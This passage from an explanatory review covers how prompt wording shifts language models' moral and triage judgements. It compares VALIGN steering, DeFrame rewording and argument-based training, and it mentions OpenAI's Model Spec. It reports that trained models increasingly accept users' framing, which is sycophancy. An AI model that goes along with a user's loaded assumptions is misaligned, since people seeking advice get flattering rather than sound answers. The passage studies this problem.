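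Dentella and colleagues describe two options, which are to try to remove every bias or to keep the biases that work well in practice. They note that the second requires someone to decide what counts as working well. For the nurses, part of that question is empirical, because the speaker test can show whether the wording tracks a relevant fact.

### Using the model's own values

*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's own values as the reference. Its method, VALIGN, changes the model's calculations while it answers, without retraining it. The researchers first ask the model what values guide its decisions and record its internal activity about two-thirds of the way through the network. When the model later faces a dilemma, they add the recorded pattern to its activity, then remove the four patterns that vary most when a description becomes more vivid or its time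 horizon changes. A system prompt also tells the model to step back from how the situation is presented and let its core values guide it.

The researchers tested three small models on moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicts between social roles. They reworded the scenarios to bring out different values, to stress short-term or long-term consequences, or to make an option more vivid. The flip rates were:

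| | No intervention | Told to be objective | System prompt about values | VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 50.7% | 20.8% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 52.3% | 21.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 53.1% | 22.0% | 21.1% |

The system prompt alone produced nearly all of the improvement for Qwen and about half of it for Llama. When models were told to be objective, their answers differed about half the time, as two unrelated answers to a question with two options would. The instruction may therefore have disrupted their answers in general without making them more sensitive to wording.

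Hwang and colleagues say their rewordings preserve the facts, but some don't. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". A post can be open to debate without being harmful, so a model that is more reluctant to censor the second post may be responding to a difference in the facts. The vivid rewordings are closer to the originals, but they changed only 9% to 17% of choices, about as many as ordinary paraphrases did (11% to 19%).

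Steadier choices were not always more accurate. On the triage cases, accuracy rose in every comparison, though sometimes only slightly. On the role conflicts, VALIGN raised Qwen's accuracy by as much as 16.5 points but lowered Mistral's by as much as 18.8. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the values they steered a model towards may have conflicted with the obligations it had to rank. A model's values also can't determine its choice between two options if they don't rank one above the other.

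### Showing the model both wordings

DeFrame, the method that Lim and colleagues propose, makes a model consider the opposite wording before it gives a final answer. The model answers the question as written and rewrites the question with the opposite wording. It then drafts a short guideline for answering both versions fairly and uses the guideline to revise its answer. This takes four calls to the model instead of one.

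Lim and colleagues tried DeFrame on eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In their main test, BBQ, the model has to choose which of two people from different social groups fits a positive or negative description, without enough information to tell. The right answer is "Unknown", but a biased model picks the person who fits the stereotype. DeFrame reduced the average bias by 93% and the gap in bias between positive and negative questions by 92%.

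Simpler methods sometimes reduced average bias without making models consistent. When Llama 3.1 8B just revised its answers about gender, its average bias score fell from 4.8 to 0.3, but the gap between the two wordings grew from 3.9 to 5.1 points. The scores for the two wordings must have been about −2.3 and +2.8, which nearly cancel out when averaged. The model was favouring the stereotype under one wording and going against it under the other. The full method reduced the gap to 2.5 points.

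People also resolved more of their moral inconsistencies when they saw both cases on one screen, so comparing wordings may well help with moral dilemmas. But BBQ is an easier test, because a model can get a perfect score for both fairness and consistency by always answering "Unknown". A nurse who asks what to do needs a more useful answer. A model that compares the nurse's question with its own rewording could also discard a real clue in the wording the nurse chose.

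### Consistent answers without better judgement

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small model on moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from the standpoint of an assigned moral theory and compared them in pairs, and training rewarded the arguments that won. The model became more consistent under reordering, but it was no less likely to side with narrators, and it got worse in other respects.

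After training, the share of the model's replies that accepted the user's framing rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. A reply accepts the framing when it takes the assumptions in a question for granted. For example, if someone asks how to make their sister apologise, a reply that offers tactics without asking whether she owes an apology has accepted the framing. The model scored its own replies. A larger model applied a much lower threshold, flagging 54.3% of replies even before training, and found an increase of 4.3 points. Because both models found an increase, the direction of the change is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

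The trained model's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4% on a test that asked for the morals of fables. Its steadiness also didn't carry over to other tasks. When it compared arguments written by people, reversing their order changed its preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to start from the easiest premise, the one in the prompt. If so, training a model to be consistent under one kind of rewording could make it easier to steer with another. A developer who tested only the order of the options would see an improvement and miss the model's greater sensitivity to other rewordings.

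### Telling the user what the wording suggests

A model could also tell the user how it has interpreted their wording. If the nurse asks "Should I keep this to myself?", the model could say that she seems reluctant to report her colleague, and that its advice would be firmer if someone had complained before. She could then correct a wrong inference. The model could instead ask about earlier complaints, so that it wouldn't need to infer them from her wording. If the reasons for and against reporting are closely matched, it could say so.

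OpenAI has a similar policy in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The rules thezvi lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* include stating assumptions, asking clarifying questions when appropriate and expressing uncertainty. OpenAI has begun to collect difficult prompts to measure how well models follow the spec.

The evidence that models can do this well is mixed and mostly indirect. In Bila and colleagues' building task, the models that asked questions freely did best, but they asked almost regardless of who was speaking, which people seeking advice might find tiresome.

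Models also struggle to recognise when preferences don't settle a choice, as the experiment with bundles of items showed, and they can wrongly treat clear choices as unsettled. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues put four worked examples in their untrained model's prompt, reordering affected its answers less than it affected the trained model's. But with those examples, the untrained model called 32 of 587 clear-cut moral cases impossible to resolve, up from 5, and accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of replies.

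Both training and test design can discourage this kind of answer. The model that learned to win arguments gave hedged or indirect advice in 6.2% of replies, down from 25.5%. A test that accepts only "agree" or "disagree" gives no credit for explaining that the answer depends on something the user left out. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* uses a more suitable scoring scheme, with a separate category for replies that split the verdict or say that it depends.

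Doctors have no chance to discuss their wording with a hospital program that ranks patients. The hospital could instead standardise the prompt with a form that always gives both the chance of survival and the chance of death, much as Zhang and colleagues did in their advice scenarios.
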